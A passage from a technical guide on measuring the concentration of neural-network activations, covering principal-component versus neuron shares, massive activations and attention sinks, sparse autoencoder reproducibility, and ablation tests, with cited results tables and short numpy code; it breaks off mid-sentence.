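More evidence that Adam causes the outliers comes from the LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, which reproduces them in a 12-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories and finds no special coordinates after training with SGD. Zhong and Andreas trained their language models on the same dataset. An optimiser effect would account for the unusually high neuron shares in their fully trained model. It would also fit the lack of any excess in the random transformers, whose frozen layers can't adapt to shared axes. Retraining the full model with a single normalisation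 scale and either OrthoAdam or SGD would test this.

However, kurtosis can't be used in place of the neuron share. Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates were outliers for every input. A coordinate that equals 50 on every input raises the kurtosis but adds nothing to the variance, so a residual stream can have clear outlier coordinates and still have a low neuron share.

These findings may not carry over to the newest models. According to *DGA-Muon* (2026), developers of open-weight models such as Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek have adopted another optimiser, Muon. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains that Muon adjusts its steps along the singular directions of each gradient matrix instead of parameter by parameter. If the gradient rotates, Muon's step rotates with it, so Muon itself favours no coordinate. But developers usually train the embeddings with Adam,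 and per-coordinate scales could still have an effect.

### Attention outputs are narrower than the stream they join

The PC share and other measures based on eigenvalues don't depend on the axes, but they vary between parts of the network. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, using ten million activations of each kind. The table gives the effective rank at a middle layer, with its percentage of the width in brackets.

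| Model and text | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mixed English | 2,506 (61%) | about 90% | 3,611 (88%) |
| GPT-2, mixed English | 515 (67%) | 703 (92%) | 656 (85%) |
| Pythia-160M, mixed English | 434 (57%) | 594 (77%) | 662 (86%) |
| Pythia-2.8B, mixed English | 1,670 (65%) | 2,252 (88%) | 2,327 (91%) |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 2,356 (58%) | 3,558 (87%) | 3,140 (77%) |
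| Qwen3-8B, code | 2,410 (59%) | 3,495 (85%) | 2,000 (49%) |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed English | 1,122 (44%) | 1,485 (58%) | 990 (39%) |

Attention outputs have a lower effective rank than MLP outputs in every row. Wang and colleagues say that attention outputs also generally have a lower effective rank than the residual stream, but in the last two rows the residual stream has the lowest. A few very strong directions in those residual streams could be the cause, since they would reduce every other direction's share of the total.

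Even the narrow attention outputs, with an effective rank of 2,506, are far less concentrated than the activations in Zhong and Andreas's small models, where the subspace has ten dimensions. Part of the difference comes from the measure, because Wang and colleagues compute effective rank from singular values instead of variances, which raises the value. They don't report neuron shares, but these would not be very informative here because an attention output uses the same arbitrary axes as the residual stream it is added to.

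They also tested how much of each activation the model needs. Setting the whole activation to zero damages the model, and they measured how much of that damage was repaired by keeping only the top components. Repairing 99% took 39.1% of the dimensions for attention outputs, 95.3% for MLP outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream. The contrast is probably stronger than these figures suggest, because the 99% standard is stricter for attention. Zeroing the residual stream breaks the model, while zeroing one layer's attention output usually does much less harm, so the 1% left unrepaired is a smaller amount of damage.

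Part of the reason lies in $W^O$. If $Z$ is the combined output of the heads, the variance of the attention output $ZW^O$ along a direction $e$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(ZW^O e) = \|v\|^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Z\hat v), \qquad v = W^O e,\quad \hat v = v/\|v\|.$$

The variance of attention's output along a direction depends on how much variance the heads supply and how much the output matrix $W^O$ stretches or shrinks it. Wang and colleagues found that the heads mostly determine the strongest directions, while the weakest directions are weak mainly because of $W^O$. In a standard design, the heads' dimensions add up to the width of the residual stream, so attention can fill the whole space only if no two heads write to overlapping subspaces.

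Low rank also affects SAEs. In SAEs with 32,768 learned directions and 32 active per token, 90% of the directions for layer 7's attention output in Llama-3.1-8B never activated, compared with 7% for the residual stream. But rank can't be the whole explanation, because the residual stream had nearly the same rank at layer 15 as at layer 7, yet 46% of its directions at layer 15 never activated. Wang and colleagues leave the cause open.

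The residual stream's high dimensionality may come largely from the embedding, which it carries through every layer. In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025, Pluralis Research) restricted the matrices that write each block's output to the residual stream to one small subspace, so the blocks' combined additions to the embedding stayed within it. They report that the models learned almost as fast as unrestricted ones, but performed worse when the token vectors were also confined to that subspace. This shows that a model can work with narrow updates, but doesn't establish that ordinary models have them. It also suggests that it would be useful to subtract the token and position vectors before computing the PC share. In Zhong and Andreas's tasks, which have few distinct tokens, this would help separate what the layers add from the concentration already in the embedding.

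### A ReLU layer behind frozen features

Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied another network with frozen random layers, but measured it at ReLU neurons. The agents learned to play Atari games from screen images. Three convolutional layers turned each input into 3,136 features, which passed through two ReLU layers of 64 neurons each before the agent chose an action. Norton froze the convolutional layers at their random starting values in some agents and trained them with the rest of the network in others.

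Norton counted a neuron as active if its mean activation was above 0.01. With frozen convolutions, 1–3 of the 64 neurons in the first ReLU layer were active in Pong, or 5–11 when the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. In Breakout, 17–26 were active, and in Space Invaders, 42 were. With trainable convolutions, 52–64 were active in these games. In Pong, making the layer 32 or 128 neurons wide didn't change the number of active neurons much.

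When so few neurons are active, the ten most variable ones must hold nearly all the variance, unless some neurons fire rarely but very strongly. The first layer in Pong is therefore almost certainly sparsified, unlike the residual streams of random transformers. This difference may be due to the part of the network measured, since the Pong layer has fixed axes and learned weights. But the task, architecture and training method also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of location.

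The result is quite different in the second ReLU layer of the same agents. In the Pong agent with five active neurons in the first layer, 54 of the 64 neurons in the second were active, with a participation ratio of 9.6. The second layer's activations were a nonlinear function of only five values, but they occupied about ten linear dimensions. This is closer to subspace selection, although Norton doesn't report the variances of single neurons. A researcher could reach opposite conclusions about this agent depending on which layer they measured.

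The participation ratio also does not always rise with the number of active neurons. In Pong agents with trainable convolutions, all 64 first-layer neurons were active in every run, but the participation ratio, which Norton's tables give for the second layer, ranged from about 11 to about 31. The four runs with a ratio below 13 reached expert play, and the five above 17 did not. Norton treats this pattern as only suggestive because there were just nine runs. In Breakout, frozen agents had fewer active neurons than the one trainable agent in the comparison (17–25 against 51) but higher participation ratios (10–17 against 3.6). The inputs also had a large effect, since the trainable agent's ratio was 8.9 in a version of the game without random repeats.

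In Norton's ablation tests, setting all but the active neurons to zero hardly changed the Pong agents' scores. This is useful evidence, because a neuron with a low average activation could still matter if it fired at rare, critical moments. Removing the active neurons dropped every Pong agent to −21, the score of random play. This result is less informative because the remaining neurons are nearly inactive, so the removal practically switches off the whole layer. In the trainable agents with 64 active neurons, it switches off the layer completely.

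In the game Freeway, the removal test showed that some agents scored just as well without their active neurons, which a count of active neurons would not have shown. An agent can do fairly well in Freeway by always moving up, so it may not need to look at the screen.

Norton also argues that the small active set forms before the agent learns to play, and suggests that its size reflects the number of useful directions in the random features. In three runs, the set settled within 15–30 million steps, long before the scores turned positive. But removing it at 5 million steps couldn't show that the agents relied on it, because they were still playing at random level. The set would also settle early if neurons had died, since a ReLU neuron that outputs zero on every input receives no gradient and can't recover by itself. Repeating the runs with an activation function that always passes some gradient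 would help distinguish these explanations.

### From sparse firing to a neuron share

Language-model MLPs also have fixed axes, but their sparse firing on each input leaves the neuron share open.

If a neuron fires with value $a$ on a fraction $p$ of inputs and is otherwise zero, its variance is $p(1-p)a^2$. In a layer of 3,072 neurons with an average firing rate of 2.7%, as in T5-Base, ten neurons might fire half the time while the others all fire at the same lower rate. If every neuron has the same value $a$, those ten hold about 3% of the layer's variance. If their values are ten times larger than the others', they hold about 77%. The layer is equally sparse on each input in both cases, but it is sparsified only in the second, where a few neurons hold most of the variance.

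### Choosing where to measure

| Question | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Does the information passed between blocks lie in a few dimensions? | PC share of the residual stream |
| What have the layers added to the input? | PC share of the residual stream after subtracting token and position vectors |
| How many dimensions does one layer write to? | PC share of its attention or MLP output, before it joins the stream |
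| Do a few neurons do most of an MLP's work? | Neuron share of the MLP hidden activations, weighted by outgoing weights |
| Do a few heads do most of the attention layer's work? | Variance of each head's output after its part of $W^O$ |
| Did training give residual coordinates a special role? | Neuron share of the residual stream against random orientations, and kurtosis |

The MLP hidden activations are the best place to measure whether a network computes by subspace selection or by sparsification. The random-transformer experiment would be more convincing if it measured both the principal-component share and the neuron share there. A low neuron share would again be unsurprising, because the MLP weights stay frozen and random, but a high one would mean that training had adjusted the embeddings to drive a few particular neurons. That effect could easily be missing from the residual-stream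 figures.

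## When one component holds most of the variance

In a trained language model, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual at a few token positions, often just the first. These massive activations can put nearly all of a layer's variance in PC1. The PC share is then close to 100%, even if the activations of ordinary tokens, which make up most of the text, vary in many directions.

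### Where massive activations come from

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the largest coordinates through several Llama and Qwen models. One or two blocks near the start write the extreme values, and the residual stream carries them through the middle layers. One or a few blocks near the end cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the MLP in the second layer writes them and the MLP in the 31st cancels them.

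In Qwen-2.5-7B, the MLPs of the fourth and fifth layers write the massive activations. Delisle and Tan found the same two MLPs by computing PC1 in the middle of the model and looking for the earlier MLPs with the largest output along it. This agreement is good evidence that PC1 in this model is the direction of the massive activations.

Both model families use gated MLPs. Sun and colleagues found that, for the affected tokens, the nonlinear function $\sigma$ passes its inputs through almost unchanged. Each hidden value is then a product of two weighted sums of the MLP's input $x$, which makes every output coordinate a quadratic function of $x$. In the few coordinates that become massive, a single direction $s$ dominates this function, so the output is roughly $\lambda\,(s^\top x)^2$ with a very large $\lambda$. These coordinates share nearly the same $s$, so they become large together and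 in nearly fixed ratios.

The first token reliably reaches this direction because it can attend only to itself, so early attention applies the same linear map to it whatever text follows. In each of the seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, over 98% of vocabulary entries produced massive activations when placed first, but rarely did so elsewhere. Full stops and newlines can also produce them, because some early attention heads make these tokens attend mostly to themselves.

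Massive activations usually occur at attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Before each attention layer, normalisation divides the activation by its length. In a token with massive activations, this shrinks everything except the few huge coordinates, so all such tokens end up as nearly the same vector. Attention heads can learn to attend to that vector when there is nothing useful to retrieve. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes this as a way for a head to contribute almost nothing, because the information it copies from the first token is close to zero.

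Attention sinks don't depend on massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained several 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their normalisation. Adding a second normalisation step after each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, while their measure of attention sinks barely changed, from 46.0% to 44.7%. Replacing normalisation with a function that acts on each coordinate separately reduced the largest activation to 153 and raised the sink measure to 61.0%. All of these models predicted text about equally well, so a dominant PC1 seems to be a side effect of common design choices rather than a requirement of language modelling.

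### How a few tokens can fill PC1

Suppose a fraction $p$ of tokens have the same vector of length $M$ added to their activations, and the activations otherwise have total variance $V$. If $V$ is unrelated to which tokens these are, the added vector contributes variance $p(1-p)M^2$ along its own direction, and so

$$\text{PC1 share} \ge \frac{p(1-p)M^2}{V + p(1-p)M^2}.$$

If $p = 1\%$, PC1 holds at least 50% of the variance when $M = 10\sqrt V$ and at least 99% when $M = 100\sqrt V$, even though 99% of the tokens are unaffected in both cases.

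PC1's share should therefore depend on text length. If each text has about one affected token, making the texts four times longer divides $p$, the fraction of affected tokens, by four, and the ratio of PC1's variance to the rest should also fall by a factor of about four. Delisle and Tan measured PC1 in Pythia-160M on texts of 128, 512 and 2,049 tokens and found shares of 87.6%, 66.6% and 33.0%. These shares give ratios of 7.1, 2.0 and 0.49, which fall by factors of 3.5 and 4.1. A published PC1 share for a language model is therefore hard to interpret unless the context length is also reported.

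Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a related result for a single text. If $x_0$ is the activation of the first token and $\theta_i$ is the angle between it and the activation $x_i$, the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of the activation matrix satisfies

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge \|x_0\|^2 + \sum_{i\ne 0}\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i.$$

The right-hand side is the sum of squared activations along the direction of $x_0$, and $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest such sum for any direction. If the first of 500 tokens is a thousand times longer than the others, this one direction has at least 99.9% of the total. The theorem concerns activations without the mean subtracted, so it doesn't apply directly to the PC share. But when a researcher pools many texts, subtracting the mean only multiplies the contribution of the affected tokens by $1-p$, which is close to 1. (If she collects only first tokens, it removes nearly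 all of their shared vector.)

They also tested the cause directly by removing the first MLP's contribution to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, a marker that many models place before the text. In LLaMA3 8B, an entropy measure of how evenly the activations spread over directions normally drops to 0.02. After the removal, it stayed at 0.4–0.5 and the attention sinks disappeared. In some other models, massive activations form in more than one stage, and the effect disappeared completely only when they removed every stage.

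### PC1's share by layer and by model

Delisle and Tan measured PC1's share of the variance in the middle layer of ten language models on encyclopedia text. It ranged from about 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The table gives some of their figures for Pythia-160M by layer, numbered from 0.

| Place in Pythia-160M | PC1, trained | PC2, trained | PC1, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0% | 4.4% | 4.5–4.9% |
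| Layer 1 | 21.0% | 4.7% | 4.2–4.9% |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 2.5% | 3.9–5.0% |
| Layer 4 | 93.3% | 0.7% | 3.8–4.6% |
| Layer 9 | 78.1% | 2.0% | 4.1–4.6% |
| Layer 10 | 45.4% | 8.0% | 4.0–4.5% |
| Layer 11 | 64.0% | 1.9% | 4.1–4.4% |
| After final normalisation | 6.0% | 2.2% | 3.9–4.1% |

The rise over the first few layers and the later fall match the life cycle that Sun and colleagues describe. Normalisation makes all activations about equally long, so the drop from 64.0% to 6.0% at the end shows that most of the component's variance came from a few very long activations.

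The variance outside PC1 becomes more concentrated by layer 4, where PC2 holds 11% of it, compared with 4.7% at the embedding. PC2's share of the total variance still falls, to 0.7%, because the variance outside PC1 is only 6.7% of the total at that layer.

The obvious remedy is to leave out the first position. Delisle and Tan tried this on six models:

| Model | PC1, all positions | PC1, first position left out |
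|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS token | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no BOS token | 8.8% | 8.7% |

It works for GPT-2, and for Llama-3.1-8B as long as the text starts with a BOS token. It fails for Qwen and Pythia, probably because they have massive activations at later positions too. About 1.3% of the tokens in this kind of text are first tokens, while the share of tokens with very long activations is 1.4% in GPT-2, 1.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 2.9% in Pythia-1.4B. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) also reports that some models have sinks away from the BOS token, and that these behave differently from the sink at the BOS token.

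The Gemma result may be partly due to how the software pads text. Some programs pad short texts on the left, which puts padding in the first array position and the BOS token later. Excluding all special tokens, not just the first array position, reduced PC1's share to 14.9%.

### When both shares are high

Massive activations sit in a few coordinates, so they can raise the neuron share along with the PC share. Let $w_1$ be PC1's share of the variance and $q_{1j}$ its weight on neuron $j$. For any set $S$ of $k$ neurons,

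$$\text{neuron share}(k) \ge w_1 \sum_{j\in S} q_{1j}^2.$$

If PC1 holds 97% of the variance and ten neurons hold 90% of its squared weight, the top-ten neuron share is at least 87%. Such a layer is sparsified by the definitions used so far. But that label describes about one token in a hundred, and the other 99 could show subspace selection or no concentration at all.

The evidence that PC1 consists of a few neurons is indirect. Sun and colleagues show that, after normalisation, a token with massive activations is approximately a combination of a few coordinate axes. They also show that such tokens in Llama 2 7B point in almost the same direction. If these tokens supply nearly all of PC1's variance, PC1 should have most of its weight on the same coordinates. Delisle and Tan don't report PC1's weights on individual neurons, although anyone who has computed PC1 already has them.

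Both shares were unusually high in Zhong and Andreas's fully trained parentheses model. They published only the top-ten totals, so a single component and a few unusual tokens could account for much of both shares here too.

### Splitting the variance along PC1

A dominant PC1 also distorts measures of how well an SAE reconstructs activations. The usual measure is the fraction of variance left unexplained, which is the average squared error divided by the total variance. Any error vector has a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it, and their squared lengths add up. So the unexplained fraction $U$ is a weighted average:

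$$U_{\text{total}} = w_1\,U_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,U_{\text{rest}}.$$

SAEs reconstruct a dominant PC1 almost perfectly, because that is the most efficient way to reduce the error. $U_{\text{PC1}}$ is then close to zero, so $U_{\text{rest}} \approx U_{\text{total}}/(1-w_1)$.

In Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 holds 99.888% of the variance, which leaves 0.112% for everything else. The SAEs miss 33.0% of that remainder, or $0.00112 \times 0.330 = 0.00037$ of the total, so they explain 99.96% of the variance overall. The fraction they miss is about 890 times larger outside PC1 than overall.

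| Model | PC1 share | Unexplained, total | Unexplained outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.03% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% |

Of the five, the Qwen SAEs leave the least total variance unexplained and the Gemma SAEs leave the most. But the Qwen SAEs leave the most unexplained when PC1 is excluded.

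The PC share can be corrected in the same way. The top $k$ components' share of the variance outside PC1 is

$$\frac{\text{PC share}(k) - w_1}{1 - w_1}.$$

Delisle and Tan found that the 64 components after PC1 explain about 41% of the variance left in Qwen's activations once PC1 is removed. With PC1 included, the same components explain more than 99.9% of the total variance. If the remaining variance were spread evenly over the other 3,583 directions, 64 of them would explain only 1.8% of it, so it is quite concentrated but nowhere near one-dimensional. The participation ratio can't show this because it is never more than $1/w_1^2$, where $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance. For GPT-2, that limit is about 1.07 whatever the other components look like.

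To get both shares outside PC1, continue the code from earlier:

```
lam, Q = np.linalg.eigh(C)
v = Q[:, -1]
C_rest = C - lam[-1] * np.outer(v, v)
```

The eigenvalues and diagonal entries of `C_rest` then replace those of `C`. Double precision matters because the remainder may be a thousandth of the total.

### What removing PC1 does to sparse autoencoders

Training the same SAE twice from different starting weights gives partly different directions. Delisle and Tan count a direction in the first SAE as shared if its cosine similarity to some direction in the second is at least 0.7. In GPT-2, 46.6% of directions were shared, but among the 50 whose removal most worsened the model's predictions, only 5.5% were.

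The explanation is that many sets of directions can rebuild PC1 equally well. Let $v$ be PC1 and $u$ any direction at right angles to it. The two directions

$$d_\pm = \cos\theta\,v \pm \sin\theta\,u$$

add up to $2\cos\theta\,v$, so the parts along $u$ cancel. Each training run can settle on a different $u$. The SAEs in question limit only how many directions are active, not how large their coefficients are, so training has no reason to prefer $v$ itself.

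Removing one of the two directions leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled. For a PC1 signal of size $a$, the resulting error is $\tfrac12 a\tan\theta$, which at $\theta = 80°$ is nearly three times the signal. The damage can therefore be large even though neither direction is meaningful on its own. Consistent with this, deleting only the sideways parts of the top 50 directions reproduced 88–100% of the damage in four models, including GPT-2 and Qwen.

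Delisle and Tan then subtracted PC1 from the activations, trained SAEs on what remained, and added PC1 back to the output. The share of the top 50 directions that recurred changed as follows:

| Model | Standard | PC1 removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0% | 94.5% |

The improvement is small in Gemma, which has the weakest PC1 and didn't have the problem to begin with. Removing one component is enough. In Pythia-160M, removing PC1 raised the figure from 4% to 86%, and removing up to 50 components gave between 74% and 90%.

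Removing PC1 changed reproducibility over all directions much less. In GPT-2 it fell slightly, from 46.6% to 44.3%. Removing PC1 mainly corrects which directions appear important, and doesn't make SAEs reproducible in general. The training objective also contributes to the problem. Penalizing large coefficients in GPT-2 raised sharing among the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9% with PC1 still present, because a pair of slanted directions needs larger coefficients than one aligned direction.

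Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found a related pattern in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Directions active on many tokens tend to come in nearly opposite pairs, one for each half of a line, and some lie almost entirely within the first principal components. They argue that such directions reflect real structure in the residual stream. This is compatible with Delisle and Tan's finding, since PC1 can reflect real structure even if its division into SAE directions is arbitrary.

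### Remedies and what they discard

| Remedy | What it discards |
|---|---|
| Leave out certain positions or very long activations | Everything about those tokens |
| Scale every activation to the same length | Differences in length between all tokens |
| Remove PC1 | Every token's variation along one direction |
| Whiten | The relative sizes of the component variances |

Excluding tokens by the norm of their activations is more reliable than excluding them by position. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan excluded activations with norms more than five times the median. This removed 0.8% of them and reduced PC1's share of the variance from 99.7% to 2.9%. The cutoff needs checking at each layer. At layer 30, a cutoff of ten times the median reduced PC1's share to 8.0%, but twenty times the median removed nothing and left it at 75%.

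Variance shares computed without the high-norm activations describe only ordinary tokens, which is often what the researcher wants. Excluding these activations is less suitable when training an SAE that must later handle all tokens. A GPT-2 SAE trained without them did well on ordinary activations, but substituting its reconstructions for all activations raised the model's loss to 5.32, compared with 4.11 for a standard SAE.

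Scaling activations to the same length is well justified in the residual stream, because blocks normalise the stream before using it. But it changes every token's activation to fix a problem in a few, and it makes activations that differ only in length identical. When used to prepare activations for SAEs, a version that also subtracts each activation's average over the neurons made little difference in GPT-2, but increased the unexplained variance outside PC1 from 32% to 47% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

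Removing PC1 keeps all the tokens. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers for sentiment, news topic and emotion on the full activations, and removing PC1 changed their average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in all eight models. It removed more information about position. In Gemma-2-9B, a linear fit to the logarithm of a token's position explained 97% of its variance with PC1 and 68% without it. PC1 should also be removed only in the analysis, because deleting it inside the running Qwen-2.5-7B raised the model's loss from 2.58 to 8.44.

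Whitening rescales the components to have equal variance. Every PC share then equals $k/d$, so full whitening can't be used to detect subspace selection. It can still help with SAEs. With the same number of coefficients, whitening reduced the error outside PC1 in Qwen-2.5-7B by 39.4%, compared with 37.6% for removing PC1. However, whitening raised the total error to 2.4 times its original value.

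The two methods may perform alike because they do nearly the same thing here. Delisle and Tan divided each component by $\sqrt{\lambda_i + \varepsilon}$, with $\varepsilon$ set to a ten-thousandth of PC1's variance. In Qwen, $\varepsilon$ is about 300 times the average variance of the other components, so the division scales most of them by almost the same factor and mainly shrinks PC1.

A researcher who can change the model can also reduce PC1's share of the variance by adding registers, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any image patch. In the image model DINOv2, PC1 holds 96.2% of the variance of the patch activations, compared with 4.0% in a version trained with registers. Adding one register to the original model after training and redirecting the output of 50 neurons into it had the same effect.

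### The order of checks

The controls described earlier can miss this problem. Testing the components on a second half of the data won't reveal it, because both halves contain first tokens. An untrained network will have a much smaller PC share, which correctly shows that training caused the concentration but says nothing about how many tokens are involved. The following checks are cheap and work best in this order:

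1. Look at the individual component variances before adding up the top ten. A PC1 many times larger than PC2, or a participation ratio close to 1, is the first warning sign.
2. Plot the length of every activation against its position. In Pythia-1.4B, the correlation between length and the activation's extent along PC1 was above 0.999.
3. Leave out the longest activations and recompute both shares. If PC1's share collapses, report the shares with and without those tokens, along with the context length.
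4. If PC1 stays large, check which tokens lie far out along it. A direction that separates ordinary tokens from one another may be part of the subspace under study, and removing it would throw away the finding.
5. List PC1's largest squared weights. If a few neurons hold most of them, a high neuron share probably has the same cause as the high PC share.
6. Compute both shares outside PC1 and compare them with random orientations of the remaining components.
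7. Repeat the measurement at neighbouring layers and after the final normalisation. A share that jumps within a layer or two and then vanishes at the end points to massive activations.

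## Testing whether the network uses the subspace

Later layers may ignore much of the variation that the PC share and the neuron share measure, and may depend on variation too small to affect either share. Ablation can test for both possibilities.

### Why variance is not importance

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to compute two unrelated features of the same input, a list of 32 binary values. The easy feature was one of the values, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned to compute both perfectly, even on new inputs, and had a separate output for each, so both features mattered equally to their behavior.

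In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) used linear regression to predict the last hidden layer's activations from each feature's value. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the activations, and the hard feature explained around 5%. On a plot of the first two principal components, the activations form two clusters that differ only in the easy feature, and the hard feature is not visible.

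A feature with little variance can still control an output, because the next layer can give it a large weight. Suppose an output score is $u^\top h$ plus a constant. If $q_i$ are the principal components and $\lambda_i$ their variances, the variance of the score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(u^\top h) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(u^\top q_i)^2.$$

Each component's contribution is its variance times the square of its weight in the output. A component with a tenth of another's variance contributes as much if its weight is about 3.2 times as large. The PC share includes only the variance.

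Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that the network used both features. They took the average difference between activations with a feature present and absent, and added multiples of it to the activations of test inputs. This changed the network's output for that feature on every input without changing its output for the other feature, except when they added extremely large multiples of the hard feature's difference. The hard feature needed smaller changes than the easy one, as expected from its smaller variance.

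The bias also affects individual neurons. More neurons carried information about the easy feature than about the hard one, and Lampinen and colleagues note that even the neurons carrying information about the hard feature usually responded more to the easy one. A list of the most variable neurons would therefore also be a poor guide to the computation.

Part of the gap comes from the order of learning, because training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Another part arises because a network can build up a nonlinear feature in many different ways, which spreads the feature's variance over several patterns. Rare features also explained less variance than common ones, partly because a feature present in a fraction $p$ of inputs has variance proportional to $p(1-p)$. A feature present in 10% of inputs therefore explains only 36% as much variance as an equally large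 one present in half.

The bias doesn't always favour easy features, so there is no standard correction for it. With moderate dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) and the Adam optimiser, the fully trained networks slightly favoured the hard feature. In some image classifiers with residual connections, shape accounted for more variance than colour, although the networks learned colour first.

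In the random transformer for modular addition, the 36.4% of layer-1 variance outside the top ten components could therefore be irrelevant or contain something the model needs for every answer.

### Keeping and removing components

The most direct test keeps only the top $k$ components. Let $Q_k$ be the matrix whose columns are those components and $\mu$ the mean activation. The researcher replaces each activation $h$ with

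$$h_{\text{keep}} = \mu + Q_k Q_k^\top (h - \mu)$$

and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The mean has to go back in, because later layers expect it even though it doesn't vary. The opposite test removes the same components:

$$h_{\text{remove}} = h - Q_k Q_k^\top (h - \mu).$$

In Python, with `Q` from the earlier call to `eigh`, one activation per row in `h`, and the mean `mu` saved before centring:

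```
Qk = Q[:, -k:]
part = (h - mu) @ Qk @ Qk.T
keep = mu + part
remove = h - part
```

It's best to find the components on one set of inputs and run the tests on another. For a language model, the researcher also has to decide whether to change every token position or only some. If they change only the last position, later attention layers can still read the full activations at earlier positions.

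Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top principal components of one network's activations. With two components, the network identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one, which needed at least four. Removing the top components instead impaired the hard feature less than the easy one. When they trained with more easy features, the hard feature moved to later components, so keeping any fixed number $k$ of top components can miss it.

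The two tests are more informative together:

| Only the top k kept | Top k removed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Output good | Output poor | The network relies on this subspace and little else |
| Output good | Output good | The same information is available outside the subspace |
| Output poor | Output poor | The network needs directions both inside and outside |
| Output poor | Output good | The network relies mainly on the smaller components |

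A good output after the subspace is removed doesn't prove that the network normally ignores it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite evidence that large language models have backup components, which are normally inactive but take over when an experimenter disables another component. A poor output doesn't prove that the network normally uses the subspace either, because the altered activations may be unlike any the later layers have received before.

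### Random directions and single neurons

The usual control repeats the test with $k$ random directions. It can rule out that any $k$ directions would work, but it is a weak comparison because ten random directions out of 1,024 hold only about 1% of the variance on average. Keeping only those ten will ruin almost any network, and removing them will rarely do much harm.

Two harder controls are more useful. The first keeps components 11 to 20 instead of 1 to 10, which tests whether the ranking matters among directions that the data do use. The second removes enough random directions to take away as much variance as the top ten components carry, which would be about 651 directions for the modular addition model. If removing the top ten components does more damage than removing 651 random directions, their variance alone can't explain their importance.

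To tell subspace selection from sparsification, the researcher also needs to compare the components with $k$ neurons. The simplest way is to keep the $k$ most variable neurons and set the others to their means. This can bias the comparison against the neurons, because correlated neurons partly duplicate one another. *Subspace Node Pruning* (Offergeld, van Gerven and Ahmad, 2024) uses this redundancy to estimate each deleted neuron's activity from the remaining ones by least squares, and builds the estimate into the next layer's weights.

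In the shared signal layer from earlier, one neuron holds 25% of the variance, but it accounts for 86% if we also use it to predict the other three neurons, compared with 92.5% for PC1. A fair test therefore includes two versions of the neuron condition, one that sets the other neurons to their means and one that sets them to their best linear predictions. Success in the second version alone isn't evidence of sparsification.

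### Harder inputs

A simplified model may behave correctly on ordinary inputs and fail on unusual ones. Friedman and colleagues (2023), as reported by Lampinen and colleagues, kept only the top principal components of a transformer's keys and queries, the vectors that determine its attention weights. The simplified transformer was accurate on inputs like those in training but didn't generalise properly to harder test sets. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the harder inputs may depend on complex features with little variance, which are the first to be lost when only the top components are kept. They show that this can happen in a small network of their own, but this doesn't establish that it explains the transformer's failures.

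Decimal addition would be a good task for checking this. A carry passes through five digits in a row in fewer than one in 10,000 random ten-digit sums, so a model that had lost the ability to handle such carries could still score above 99.99% on random problems. Testing the top components on sums chosen to have long carries would reveal the loss.

### Compression as evidence

Engineers run similar tests when they try to shrink networks. If a network performs a task just as well after they delete most directions, the deleted directions weren't necessary for that task.

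*Principal Component Networks* (Waleffe and Rekatsinas, 2020) gives an early example. A network with 450 hidden neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits, reached 98% accuracy. Just over 40 principal components of its hidden layer had a variance above 0.1. This was only a measurement of variance, and the 98% is the accuracy of the full network, not of a network restricted to those components. The cutoff was also an absolute variance, so the count doesn't tell us what fraction of the total variance those components held.

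They then turned the idea into a training method. They train a wide network for a few epochs (passes through the data), find the principal components of its activations, rewrite the next layer's weights in terms of the largest ones, and continue training the smaller network. For activations $h$ written as a row and a layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$, the replacements are

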